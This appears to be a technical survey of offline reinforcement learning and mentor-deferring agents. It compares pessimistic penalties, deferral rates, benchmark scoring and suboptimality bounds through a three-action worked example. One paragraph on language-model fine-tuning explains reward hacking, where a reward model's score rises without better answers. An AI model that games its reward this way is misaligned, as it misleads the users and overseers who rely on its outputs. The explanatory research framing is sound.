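# Measuring the Capability Cost of Pessimism in Offline Reinforcement Learning and Mentor-Deferring Imitation

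## Learning from records and learning from a mentor

Offline reinforcement learning trains a decision-making system from a fixed set of recorded actions and rewards, with no further trials. Imitation learning trains a system to copy a mentor, a trusted person or policy that can choose actions for it. Both are attractive where experiments are expensive or dangerous, as in medicine or driving, but they become unreliable where training data are sparse. Designers can make such a system more cautious by having it assume the worst about whatever the data leave uncertain, which researchers call pessimism, or by having it defer to the mentor when it is unsure. Either method can lower performance on the task. The capability cost of the safety measure is this loss in performance relative to a named reference policy.

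### Policies, returns and values

The learning system, or *agent*, starts in a situation (the *state*), chooses an *action*, receives a number (the *reward*) and moves to a new state. A *policy* gives the probability of choosing each action in each state. The *return* is the total reward over a run. Later rewards are usually shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ give a return of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂.

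Most tasks involve chance, so the same policy can earn different returns on different runs. The *value* of a state under a policy is the average return the policy earns from that state. The *Q-function*, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. An agent that had the best policy's Q-function could act optimally by choosing the action with the highest Q-value in each state. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, measure a policy's shortfall by its suboptimality, which is the best policy's expected return minus the policy's own.

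For the best policy, Q(s, a) equals the immediate reward plus γ times the expected highest Q-value in the next state. Q-learning, a standard training method, applies this equation by moving each estimate towards the recorded reward plus γ times the highest current estimate in the next state. Taking this maximum causes much of the trouble with learning from fixed data.

In ordinary, online reinforcement learning, the agent gathers its own data. If it overrates an action, it tries the action, gets less reward than expected and lowers its estimate. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes pursuing the same goal using only data that has already been collected. In its health care example, an algorithm learns from the treatment histories of real patients, with the physicians' decisions as the actions, because letting a half-trained policy treat patients would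 be unsafe. The policy that produced the record (here, the physicians' habits) is called the *behaviour policy*. To improve on it, the learned policy has to depart from what the physicians usually did, which means predicting the results of actions they seldom or never took.

*Behaviour cloning* avoids that prediction. It copies the recorded actions by supervised learning and makes no use of the rewards.

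### A three-action example

Suppose a record holds 100 choices among three actions, with rewards between 0 and 1. There is one state and each episode ends after one choice, so an action's Q-value is its average reward.

| Action | Times recorded | Average recorded reward | True average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| B | 16 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| C | 4 | 0.75 | 0.20 |

The behaviour policy takes A 80% of the time, B 16% and C 4%, so it earns 0.80 × 0.60 + 0.16 × 0.70 + 0.04 × 0.20 = 0.60 on average. The best policy always takes B and earns 0.70. A learner that picks the action with the highest recorded average picks C, which has a recorded average of 0.75 but a true average of 0.20. Its suboptimality is 0.50, and it earns 0.40 less than the behaviour policy.

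Behaviour cloning earns 0.60 here, whether it copies the actions in their recorded proportions or always picks the most common one. Because it doesn't use the recorded rewards, it can't identify B as the better action, but it also isn't affected by C's average, which is high by luck.

### Why the highest estimate is so often wrong

C's four trials went unusually well, and choosing by the highest average makes accidents of this kind matter much more than they otherwise would. Suppose three options are all worth exactly zero, and each is estimated with an independent, normally distributed error of standard deviation 1. Each estimate is correct on average, but the largest of the three has an expected value of 0.85. In general, the expected maximum of several noisy estimates is at least as large as the maximum of their expectations. In *The optimizer's curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed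 that people who choose the option with the highest estimate should expect disappointment on average, even when the estimates are unbiased.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a two-step example. One move ends the run with a reward of 0. The other leads to a state with many actions, each with a mean reward of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. The agent should end the run at once, but it may choose the other move because some of the many noisy scores will look good by chance.

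Actions with few records contribute most of this error. *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (2022) shows that the bias of the maximum over M options is at most the square root of the product of (M − 1)/M and the sum of the estimates' variances. The variance of an average over N trials is proportional to 1/N. If single trials of A, B and C are equally noisy, the variances of their averages are proportional to 1/80, 1/16 and 1/4, so C accounts for about 77 percent of the sum with only 4 percent of the records.

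If C gives a reward of 1 a fifth of the time and nothing otherwise, the chance that at least three of four trials are rewarded is 2.7 percent. That is rare for one action, but a realistic record covers many states, each with its own seldom-tried actions. Among 25 actions like C, the chance that at least one looks this good is about 50 percent.

Jin, Yang and Wang trace the damage to what they call spurious correlation. If someone fixes a policy before seeing the record, the errors in its estimated value average out to zero. But a policy chosen from the record depends on the same random rewards that produced the errors, so it tends to pick actions whose values are overestimated. Jin and colleagues distinguish this from intrinsic uncertainty, the shortage of information about the best action (sixteen trials of B, in the example), which no algorithm can remove.

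A larger record reduces sampling noise, but that is not always enough to ensure a good choice. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case with unlimited data, spread evenly over all the options, in which the chosen option earns nothing. The fitted model is accurate on average over the data, but its form does not match the truth everywhere, and optimising against it selects an option where it is badly wrong.

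### Three kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations or actions in the training data and those that occur in use. Researchers use the term for at least three problems, and a solution to one may not solve another.

The choice of C is an example of action shift, in which the learned policy comes to prefer actions that are rare in the data. The problem compounds over several steps because the Q-learning target contains the highest estimate in the next state, and that estimate may belong to an action that the record does not contain there. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) describes how training moves the policy towards actions with wrongly high Q-values, which no trial ever corrects. The inflated values then enter the next round of targets. Levine and colleagues reproduce an experiment in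 which a standard algorithm learned offline to control a simulated running robot. Its return rose at first and then fell sharply as training continued, and larger datasets did not generally prevent the fall.

Standard methods can still do very well when the behaviour policy picks actions uniformly at random, because no action is then outside the data. Levine and colleagues also cite a Q-learning system that learned effective robotic grasping from about 500,000 logged attempts, though further online training improved it considerably.

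One way to measure the mismatch is to divide how often a policy takes an action in a state by how often that state-action pair occurs in the data. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) uses the largest such ratio for the best policy as its measure of distribution shift. A value of 1 means the data match the best policy's behaviour. In the example, the best policy always takes B, which makes up 16 percent of the record, so the measure is 6.25. The same ratio for a policy that always takes C is 25.

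State shift arises when a deployed policy's small errors lead it into states that the record does not cover. Behaviour cloning shows this most clearly. Suppose a clone picks the wrong action with probability ε in the states that its mentor visits. A single mistake can put it in a state the mentor never visited, where it has no examples to copy, and it may go on making mistakes until the run ends. There are T steps at which it can make that first mistake, and each can spoil up to T steps, so the clone can spoil up to T²ε extra steps on average. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) note in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that this worst case occurs in some problems. For a run of 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, T²ε is 10 spoiled steps, compared with the 0.1 that the error rate alone would suggest.

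Ross and colleagues' answer, an algorithm named DAgger, needs a mentor who can answer questions. It works in rounds:

1. The learner trains on runs performed by the mentor.
2. The learner acts, and so reaches states of its own making.
3. The mentor labels each of those states with the action that the mentor would have taken.
4. The learner retrains on all the data so far, and the cycle repeats.

During data collection the mentor may also choose some of the actions, a share that shrinks towards zero. The extra loss now grows as uTε, where ε is the error rate in states that the learner itself reaches and u is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the mentor takes over straight afterwards. If the mentor can recover from any mistake within a few steps, u stays small and the extra loss grows only in proportion to T. If a mistake can't be corrected, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee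 is no better than the one for plain cloning. DAgger consults the mentor only during training, whereas the mentor-deferring agents discussed later can still consult the mentor while they work.

Action shift and state shift can both occur in an unchanged environment, but the environment may also change after training. If B's true reward fell from 0.70 to 0.30 the day after the record closed, its sixteen trials would not reveal the drop, and neither would thousands more from before the change. The number of records measures only how well the data cover an action under the old conditions.

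Chi and colleagues describe a separate line of work, distributionally robust reinforcement learning, that deals with changes in how actions lead to new states. The designer defines a set of environments close to the original, for instance by letting next-state probabilities shift by at most σ, and the agent maximises its return in the worst of them. The designer has to choose σ because it can't be determined from the record. Pessimism about thin data may happen to help when the environment changes, but the argument so far doesn't guarantee that.

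### Language models as policies

Fine-tuning a large language model fits the same framework, with the model as the policy, the prompt as the state and a whole answer as the action. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, as Chi and colleagues describe it, people compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a *reward model* to their choices. The reward model is a learned stand-in for human judgement that scores answers, and a wider gap between two scores means a higher probability that people prefer the higher-scoring answer. Fine-tuning then maximises the average score minus λ times the *KL divergence* from the *base policy*, the model that the fine-tuned one must stay close to. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. It is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one. In the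 example, using natural logarithms, the divergence from the behaviour policy is 0.22 for always taking A, 1.83 for always taking B and 3.22 for always taking C. The penalty is largest for the rarest action, regardless of that action's value. The reward model is itself an estimate from a finite record, so maximising its score can lead to the same mistake as picking C. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when the score rises but the answers do not get better at the intended task.

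### Assuming the worst, or asking

An online learner could start with a high estimate of C, because it could try C a few more times and correct the estimate if it was wrong. According to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), online algorithms raise their estimates where data are scarce to encourage visits, while offline algorithms lower them because they can't make further visits. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this conservatism as the field's dominant design principle. Some methods subtract a penalty that grows as the records thin out, and conservative Q-learning lowers doubtful Q-values during training.

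A learner pessimistic enough to reject C may also reject B, which has only sixteen trials to A's eighty, and choose A. It then earns 0.60, which is no worse than the behaviour policy but 0.10 below the best policy. The learner also cannot tell from the record that C is a bad action. If C's true average had been 0.75, as recorded, choosing A would have earned 0.15 less than choosing C.

An agent that can ask a mentor who knows about B doesn't have to guess how much weight to give four or sixteen trials, and it earns 0.70 by letting the mentor choose. If the mentor only repeats the behaviour policy, the agent earns 0.60. Both kinds of deferral use the mentor's time, and an agent that asks at every step saves no work. Rules for deferral differ mainly in what counts as being unsure, which affects the *deferral rate*, the share of decisions that the agent hands over. An open question for both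 pessimism and deferral is how much reward they give up, and relative to which policy. Deferral also raises the questions of how often the mentor has to answer and whether the agent asks less often as it learns.

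## How the cost of caution is measured

The capability cost of caution is a reference policy's expected return minus the cautious policy's. In the running example, a cautious learner that always picks A earns 0.60 per decision, so its cost is positive if the reference policy earns more than that and negative if it earns less. Researchers use several different reference policies, so the same cautious policy can have a positive cost against one and a negative cost against another.

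### The choice of reference

In the example, the best policy earns 0.70, the learner without pessimism 0.20 and the behaviour policy 0.60.

| Policy | Reward | Cost against the best policy | Cost against the learner without pessimism | Cost against the behaviour policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.60 | 0.10 | −0.40 | 0.00 |
| Always B | 0.70 | 0.00 | −0.50 | −0.10 |
| Always C | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.40 |

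The cost of caution relative to the best policy is the suboptimality defined earlier, which is never negative. This measure works well in proofs, but people rarely know the best policy outside a simulator.

Measuring the cost against the learner without pessimism isolates the effect of pessimism, but the result from a single record can be misleading. Picking A gained 0.40 only because C turned out to be bad. An estimate of this cost therefore has to average over many records, including those where the learner without pessimism was lucky.

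Someone deciding whether to replace current practice would naturally compare the new policy with the behaviour policy. A mentor is a different baseline unless the mentor also produced the recorded data. A policy that always picks A scores 0.10 lower than a mentor who always picks B.

In real results too, an offline method can score above or below a baseline. *Treatment Stitching with Schrödinger Bridge for Enhancing Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares offline learners with a random policy, the standard of care and behaviour cloning on EpiCare, a simulator of medical treatment. EDAC, an offline method, scored lower than behaviour cloning, while conservative Q-learning scored the highest of all.

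### The D4RL normalised score

Much of the evidence on pessimism comes from a benchmark collection called D4RL. Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *D4RL*, released recorded datasets for tasks such as robot locomotion, maze navigation and driving, each with a simulator for testing the learned policy. Because the tasks have very different reward scales, they convert every return to a normalised score:

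normalised score = 100 × (score − random) / (expert − random)

Here "random" is the average return of an agent that picks actions uniformly at random, and "expert" is the return of a reference policy chosen for the domain. In the running example, a random agent earns 0.50, so with B as the expert, A scores 50, B scores 100 and C scores −150. Always picking A loses a seventh of the best reward but half of the normalised score, because the random agent's return is already fairly high.

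The conversion also varies between tasks. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the reference returns for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, as −280.18 and 12,135, so one point there is worth about 124 units of return. The "expert" reference also differs. In D4RL's traffic tasks and simpler mazes, it is the score of the hand-designed controller that collected the data, while in the driving and kitchen tasks it is an estimate of the highest possible score. A score of 90 can therefore mean 10 points below either that controller or the estimated maximum, depending on the task.

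Averaging over tasks removes more information. A method that scores 100 on one task and 0 on another has the same average as one that scores 50 on both. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, tested ten algorithms on nine D4RL datasets and found that none did well on all of them. Three algorithms that learn a model of the environment failed to beat behaviour cloning on any dataset outside locomotion, the area their inventors had tuned them for.

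Tuning matters even more, because it can reverse the sign of the cost. An offline learner has settings that someone must choose, and researchers often choose them by running many trained policies in the simulator and keeping the best. This uses the online trials that offline learning is supposed to avoid. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2021), in *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, reanalysed published results to find the expected best return when a user can try only a limited number of policies, picked at random. On Hopper, a simulated hopping robot, they found:

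| Policies tried online | Behaviour cloning | Conservative Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1794 | 1773 |
| 3 | 2179 | 2072 |
| 30 | not available | 2832 |

Reports usually compare final scores, which here are 2832 for conservative Q-learning and 2179 for cloning, a difference of 653. But the original experimenters tried 30 settings for conservative Q-learning and only three for cloning. If only one policy could be tested, the expected score would be 21 lower with conservative Q-learning than with cloning.

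Fu and colleagues foresaw the problem and set aside separate tasks for tuning. Five years later, Jackson and colleagues still judged reported scores "often not directly comparable" because tuning budgets differed. Their protocol fixes the range of settings across datasets and reports performance for each number of test episodes. It also treats every test episode as a noisy measurement, which revealed that some policies had a lower average return than their rivals but a higher best episode. A user who had seen only a few episodes could mistakenly prefer these policies, much as the naive learner prefers C.

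### Scoring safety separately

The normalised score reflects harm only if the reward does. Suppose a rule forbids C. The behaviour policy and the learner that always picks A both earn 0.60 and score 50, but the behaviour policy breaks the rule in 4 percent of its decisions and the learner never does. Counting constraint violations shows this difference.

*MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) scores reward and safety separately in a benchmark of simulated sepsis patients. The reward follows a standard score of organ failure, with a penalty for using drugs that raise blood pressure. The safety measure tracks blood lactate during treatment.

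*Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-world Treatment Optimization Applications* (2023) reports estimated value, constraint satisfaction and agreement with the standard of care. In its diabetes application, conservative Q-learning agreed with the standard of care on 62.5 percent of recommendations, while a Q-learning method without pessimism agreed on 1.5 percent. Both had a higher estimated value than the standard of care. The paper estimates value by reweighting recorded cases, and a policy that rarely chooses the recorded treatment leaves few cases to reweight. The low agreement is therefore a reason to distrust the estimate for the method without pessimism, though it doesn't prove that the method's recommendations were harmful. Fu and colleagues chose simulators for D4RL partly because they thought such estimates were not yet reliable enough.

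Catastrophes need their own measure because a rare one hardly changes an average. Suppose a policy scores 0.70 except that one decision in a thousand ends in a catastrophe scored at −10. Its average is still about 0.69, well above A's 0.60. Testing may also miss the problem, because 100 trials would contain no catastrophe about 90 percent of the time. Seeing none in 100 trials shows, with 95 percent confidence, only that the rate is below about 3 percent. Some mentor-deferring agents, covered later, are designed to keep the probability of catastrophe low.

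Another safety measure is the gap between measured and true reward. For C in the example it is 0.75 − 0.20 = 0.55. *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓp Confidence Sets* (2022) shows how this gap contributes to suboptimality. Write V for true value, V̂ for estimated value, π\* for the best policy and π̂ for the policy that the learner chooses. Then

V(π\*) − V(π̂) = [V(π\*) − V̂(π\*)] + [V̂(π\*) − V̂(π̂)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)]

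The first bracket measures how far the learner undervalues the best policy, and the third measures how far it overvalues the policy it picks. The second can't be positive, because the learner picks the policy with the highest estimate. For the learner that picks C, the three brackets are 0, −0.05 and 0.55, which add up to its suboptimality of 0.50.

If a pessimistic learner lowers its estimates to 0.55 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.15 for C, it picks A, and the brackets become 0.20, −0.05 and −0.05, which add up to 0.10. Because its estimates never exceed the true values, the learner can't overvalue anything, and the remaining loss comes from undervaluing B.

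Even an accurate estimate can mislead if the reward is a poor proxy for what people want. For example, a treatment policy might improve an organ-failure score without improving survival, and detecting this requires measuring an outcome that the reward leaves out.

### Scoring an agent that can ask

A deferring agent's reward depends on how readily it asks for help, so *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) plots performance against deferral rate. The experiments use CoinRun, a video game in which an agent earns 10 for reaching a coin and 0 otherwise. The coin is always at the far right during training but can be anywhere in the test levels, where the agent tends to run past it. When the agent's uncertainty crosses a threshold, a second agent, trained on the test levels, chooses the action. Varying the threshold changes the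 deferral rate and gives the different points on the curve.

One method is better than another if its curve is higher at every deferral rate. If the curves cross, the methods can be compared by the area under each curve, which serves as a summary. Trinh and colleagues left a penalty for asking out of the reward because the burden of asking, relative to the harm at stake, varies so much between applications.

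Deferring at random is a useful baseline. In the running example, suppose the agent picks A on its own and its mentor always picks B. If the agent defers at random on a share d of its decisions, it earns 0.60 + 0.10d. No rule that defers equally often can do better here, because there is only one state. Where states differ, a good rule does better than random deferral by deferring in the states where the agent would otherwise choose badly.

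Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, put a price on asking. Their benchmark, YRC-Bench (short for "yield and request control"), subtracts a charge at every deferral:

adjusted reward = R − p × R̄

R is the reward from the environment. R̄ is the mentor's average reward per action, calculated by running the mentor alone on the test tasks and dividing its mean return per episode by the mean episode length. The query price p lies between 0 and 1. At p = 1, an agent that defers every decision to the mentor earns a net reward of about zero.

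With the mentor who always picks B, R̄ is 0.70. At p = 0.2, each deferral subtracts 0.14, so an agent that always defers nets 0.56. An agent that defers on 5 percent of decisions and otherwise picks B itself nets 0.70 − 0.05 × 0.14 = 0.693.

| Agent | Net reward at p = 0 | Net reward at p = 0.2 | Area for p from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defers | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| Defers on 5%, otherwise picks B | 0.70 | 0.693 | 0.68 |
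| Never defers, picks A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Never defers, picks C | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Whether an agent should defer depends on what it would have done alone. If it would have picked C, deferring is worth the charge at any p below about 0.71. If it would have picked A, deferring is worth the charge only when p is below about 0.14, so at p = 0.2 the agent does better acting alone.

The last column gives the summary Danesh and colleagues recommend when a user's query price is unknown. It is the area under the curve of mean return against p, which they approximate from six evenly spaced prices, with error bars from resampling test episodes. The area gives low and high prices equal weight, so its ranking can be wrong for a particular user. Never asking and picking A has a much larger area than always deferring, although always deferring earns more whenever p is below 0.14. Danesh and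 colleagues acknowledge that real query prices change with context, whereas theirs stay fixed.

Other researchers reward deferral. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2025) scores a policy that declines to choose between two treatments at the average of their outcomes plus a small bonus. With A and B as the treatments and a bonus of 0.06, abstaining scores 0.71, which is higher than the best policy's score, though neither treatment yields 0.71 on average.

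*Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes* (2020) adds a bonus to the reward for the doctor's action, and compares the algorithm with doctors only on the cases the algorithm keeps. This comparison favours the algorithm, because the bonus encourages it to hand over cases that doctors handle well and keep those where doctors are likely to err. The combined performance of doctor and algorithm on all cases would better measure the system's value.

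### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

A comparison of pessimism with deferral should give both systems the same data. If the deferring agent also learns from its mentor's answers, the pessimistic learner needs equivalent extra data. Otherwise the experiment measures the value of the extra data.

The mentor's quality has to be held fixed and reported with the results. In YRC-Bench, the charge for a deferral is proportional to the mentor's own reward, so deferring to a worse mentor incurs a smaller charge. At p = 0.2, the charge would be 0.12 instead of 0.14 for a mentor who merely repeats the behaviour policy and earns 0.60. An experiment that varies the mentor should therefore also report a charge in fixed units.

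Both systems must face the same distribution shift. D4RL pairs each dataset with a simulator of the same task, so its scores mainly measure how well a learner handles gaps in the data. YRC-Bench changes the tasks between training and testing, and its mentors are competent on the new ones. Results for deferral under shift depend partly on how much the mentor knows. If B's true reward falls to 0.30, a mentor who notices will pick A and earn 0.60, while one who keeps picking B will earn 0.30.

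The tuning budget should cover deferral thresholds as well as pessimism settings, and count every online trial. For example, *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (Berthelot, Preux and Akrour, 2026) compares five ways of using an expert controller during reinforcement learning, with the same underlying algorithm, experts and number of tuning trials, and 50 or 100 random seeds per task. It scores each result as (return − expert's return) / (ceiling − expert's return), where the ceiling is the highest return physically possible. A score of zero matches the expert, and a negative score is worse than the expert.

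They also degraded the expert on purpose, and this changed the ranking. On a simulated flight task with the original expert, the method with the highest return let the expert act for the first part of training and then switched to the learner. It earned 9,651, against 9,409 for a method that chooses between expert and learner at every step. With a badly tuned expert, the first method's return fell to −6,590 and the second's to −4,745.

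No published study appears to test pessimistic offline learners and mentor-deferring agents in the same environment under matched conditions. Berthelot and colleagues left out methods that learn from a fixed dataset because those "need different fairness conventions". MedGym includes conservative Q-learning, but none of the algorithms it lists defers to a mentor.

*Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2021) is the closest study. Its system uses recorded data to estimate whether deferring to the expert now would give a better long-term outcome than waiting one more step. In a synthetic environment whose rules change over time, the system scored 8.03 while deferring on 51 percent of decisions. The expert alone scored 5.49, and the policy without deferral scored −1.80. The combination can beat the expert because the policy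 and the expert are each better in some situations. The capability cost is therefore −2.54 relative to the expert and −9.83 relative to the policy without deferral.

These figures don't include a penalty for asking the mentor for help. With YRC-Bench's penalty at p = 0.2, the system would net about 7.47 and constant deferral about 4.39. Joshi and colleagues compared their system with other deferral methods but not with a pessimistic offline learner, so their results don't show whether pessimism would have recovered some of the same loss without a mentor.

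## Subtracting uncertainty from estimated values

One way to keep a learner from picking C is to subtract a penalty from each option's estimate, which is larger the fewer records there are for that option, and then choose the highest result. Jin and colleagues built this idea into pessimistic value iteration, an algorithm for tasks with many steps, and proved a limit on how much return it can lose.

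### Pessimistic value iteration

Suppose each run lasts H steps and each reward lies between 0 and 1. The *backup* of an action is its expected immediate reward plus the expected value of the state it leads to. The algorithm starts at the last step, after which there is nothing left to earn, and works backwards. At each step h, it does the following:

1. It estimates the backup of every action in every state from the record, using the state values it has already calculated for step h + 1.
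2. It calculates a penalty Γ(s, a) for each estimate, which is larger where the record holds less information.
3. It subtracts the penalty and clips the result to between 0 and H − h + 1, the most that the remaining steps can pay.
4. It picks the action with the highest result in each state, which gives the policy for step h.
5. It uses that highest result as the value of the state and moves back to step h − 1.

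Each state's value therefore includes the penalties from later steps, which can add up. Suppose that before facing A, B and C, the agent could stop and collect 0.60, a reward with so many records that its penalty is negligible. With a penalty of 0.5/√n, where n is the number of trials, B has the highest score of the three actions, 0.575. The agent therefore values the three-action state at 0.575 and stops. If it had continued, it would have picked B and earned 0.70, so the penalty reduces its reward by 0.10 even though it ranks B correctly.

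The guarantee requires penalties large enough that, with probability at least 1 − ξ, every estimated backup lies within its penalty of the true backup, for all states, actions and steps at once. Jin and colleagues call a penalty with this property an uncertainty quantifier. They assume only that the recorded rewards and next states come from the environment in which the policy will run. The people who collected the data may have chosen actions in any way, even adaptively. If the environment changes after the data are collected, the assumption fails and the guarantee no longer holds.

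### Where the loss comes from

The previous section split the suboptimality of a single choice into three brackets. Jin and colleagues prove a version for longer tasks, in which each part adds up errors over a run. Let ι be the true backup of an action, calculated with the learner's own value for the next state, minus the learner's final estimate Q̂. A positive ι means that the learner undervalues the action. Write π\* for the best policy, π̂ for the learned one and E for an average over the runs that a policy produces. Then

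suboptimality = −Σ E_π̂[ι] + Σ E_π\*[ι] + Σ E_π\*[Q̂(s, π\*) − Q̂(s, π̂)]

The sum −Σ E_π̂[ι] is the spurious correlation described earlier, and it measures how far the learner overvalues the actions it then takes. The sum Σ E_π\*[ι] is the intrinsic uncertainty, and it measures how far the learner undervalues the best policy's actions. The last sum is the optimisation error, which again can't be positive for this learner.

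Pessimism removes the spurious correlation. A raw estimate can exceed the truth by at most Γ, so after the learner subtracts Γ it can't exceed the truth at all, and −Σ E_π̂[ι] is zero or negative. That leaves the intrinsic uncertainty. A raw estimate may already be too low by Γ before the learner subtracts another Γ, which explains the factor of 2 in the resulting bound:

suboptimality ≤ 2 Σ E_π\*[Γ(s, a)]

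The average here covers only the states and actions that the best policy visits. A single choice among A, B and C, where B is the best action, shows why it can leave out the rest. If the penalties are valid, the chosen action's true value is at least its penalised score, which is at least B's penalised score because the learner picked the highest. B's penalised score is in turn at least B's true value minus twice B's penalty. This argument doesn't depend on how often A or C appears in the record.

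Jin and colleagues call this an oracle property because the learner's guarantee depends only on the relevant data, even though the learner doesn't know in advance which data are relevant. This property also explains how a pessimistic learner can beat the behaviour policy. Most of the recorded actions can be mediocre, as long as the record contains enough of the best ones.

Earlier theory often required much more of the data. Yin and Wang (2021), in *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism*, compare several assumptions about coverage, from the strongest, that the behaviour policy tries every action in every reachable state, to the weakest, that it sometimes tries whatever one best policy would do. If the record doesn't cover the best policy at all, a weaker guarantee remains. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) shows that,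 for a single choice, the pessimistic rule does nearly as well as any policy that the record covers well. If the record had no trials of B, the learner could still count on doing about as well as choosing A.

### Upper and lower bounds for linear problems

To turn the general bound into numbers, Jin and colleagues study problems in which a known function describes each state-action pair by a list φ of d features, and expected rewards and next-state probabilities are linear in those features. The learner estimates backups by regression. It adds up the matrices φφᵀ over the recorded pairs at a given step, plus the identity matrix, to get a matrix Λ, and sets the penalty to

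Γ(s, a) = M × √(φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ)

The square root is small where the record contains many pairs with similar features. If every state-action pair has its own feature, it equals 1/√(N + 1), where N is the number of times the pair occurs in the record at that step. The multiplier M is a constant times dH√log(2dHK/ξ), where K is the number of recorded runs. The general bound then becomes

suboptimality ≤ 2M Σ E_π\*[√(φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ)]

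If the record's coverage of the best policy grows in proportion to K, this bound shrinks roughly as 1/√K, so halving it takes about four times as much data.

Jin and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For any algorithm, there is a linear problem and a dataset for which the expected ratio of the suboptimality to Σ E_π\*[√(φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ)] is at least a fixed positive constant. The same sum appears in both bounds, so in the worst case no algorithm can improve on the pessimistic one by more than the factor M times a constant.

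That factor can be large, since dH alone is 1,000 with 10 features and 100 steps. Jin and colleagues reduce the d in M to √d by using a separate part of the record for each step, which leaves fewer runs per step.

For problems with finitely many states and actions, Yin and Wang recover some of the performance lost to pessimism by changing the penalty, using the same data. They consider a penalty proportional to H/√n too crude, because it treats every action as if its outcomes varied as widely as possible. Their replacement is roughly √(variance/n) + H/n, with the variance estimated from the record. The number of runs needed for a given accuracy then grows as H³ instead of H⁴. When actions have fully predictable results, the variance term vanishes and the error shrinks as 1/n.

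### The penalty in the running example

In the three-action example, each action's score is its recorded average minus c/√n. The table shows how the chosen action and the parts of the loss change with c.

| | c = 0 | c = 0.5 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of A | 0.600 | 0.544 | 0.488 |
| Score of B | 0.700 | 0.575 | 0.450 |
| Score of C | 0.750 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| Choice | C | B | A |
| Spurious correlation | 0.550 | −0.125 | −0.112 |
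| Intrinsic uncertainty | 0.000 | 0.125 | 0.250 |
| Optimisation error | −0.050 | 0.000 | −0.038 |
| Suboptimality | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.100 |

The learner picks C when c is below 0.2, B when it is between 0.2 and about 0.72, and A when it is higher.

The 0.10 lost at c = 1 comes from the penalty, because a smaller penalty on the same data would have led the learner to choose B. Other losses come from the data. If single rewards have a standard deviation of about 0.45, then B would have the lower average in about one in five records with 16 trials of B and 80 of A. Any rule that subtracts more from the action with fewer trials would then prefer A, and so would a rule that subtracts nothing. A learner with a built-in preference for B would avoid this loss but do worse in problems where A is better, so a learner that faces both kinds of problem can't avoid the loss in both.

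A penalty that satisfies the theory may be far too large for a short record. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* uses √(log(2k/δ)/(2n)) for k actions with rewards between 0 and 1, where δ is the allowed probability of error. For three actions and δ = 0.05, c is 1.55. The scores are then 0.43 for A, 0.31 for B and −0.02 for C, so the learner picks A. It would pick A for any δ below 1, because the formula always gives a c above 0.72. With the same averages and proportions, the learner would pick B at δ = 0.05 only if the record had about 460 choices instead of 100.

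Conversely, c = 0.5 finds the best action without satisfying the theory's condition, because C's recorded average is 0.55 too high and its penalty is only 0.25. Covering that error requires c of at least 1.1, and the learner then picks A and loses 0.10. The bound, twice B's penalty, is then 0.55, so it predicts the actual loss poorly. People who use these methods therefore usually tune the penalty and give up the formal guarantee.

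Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2025), in *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning*, look for the least pessimism that still keeps a chosen error rate, where an error means that a policy's true average reward falls below its estimate. Their method estimates a policy's reward as its lowest average reward under any model of the environment within a set distance of the data. They prove that, for long records, no estimator whose error rate falls at least as fast is less conservative. However, the time their method takes to evaluate a policy grows exponentially with the number of states and actions.

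The shape of the penalty also matters. *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓp Confidence Sets* proves that pessimistic rules built on differently shaped confidence sets can lose different amounts on the same problem. Some avoidable loss may therefore remain even when c is well tuned.

### Penalties from counts, ensembles and learned models

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a version of Q-learning that goes through the record one transition at a time and subtracts a penalty at each update, without building a model of the environment. Counting works when states and actions recur exactly, but a robot's joint angles almost never repeat, so almost every count would be zero or one.

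Researchers then often train an *ensemble*, several networks that learn the same quantity from different starting points or different samples of the data. Their predictions tend to be similar where data are plentiful and to differ elsewhere, so the spread of the predictions can replace 1/√n. The algorithm in *UNIQ* (2026), for example, subtracts a multiple of this spread from the estimated value of the next state. Conservative Q-learning, covered in the next section, lowers values without a separate uncertainty estimate.

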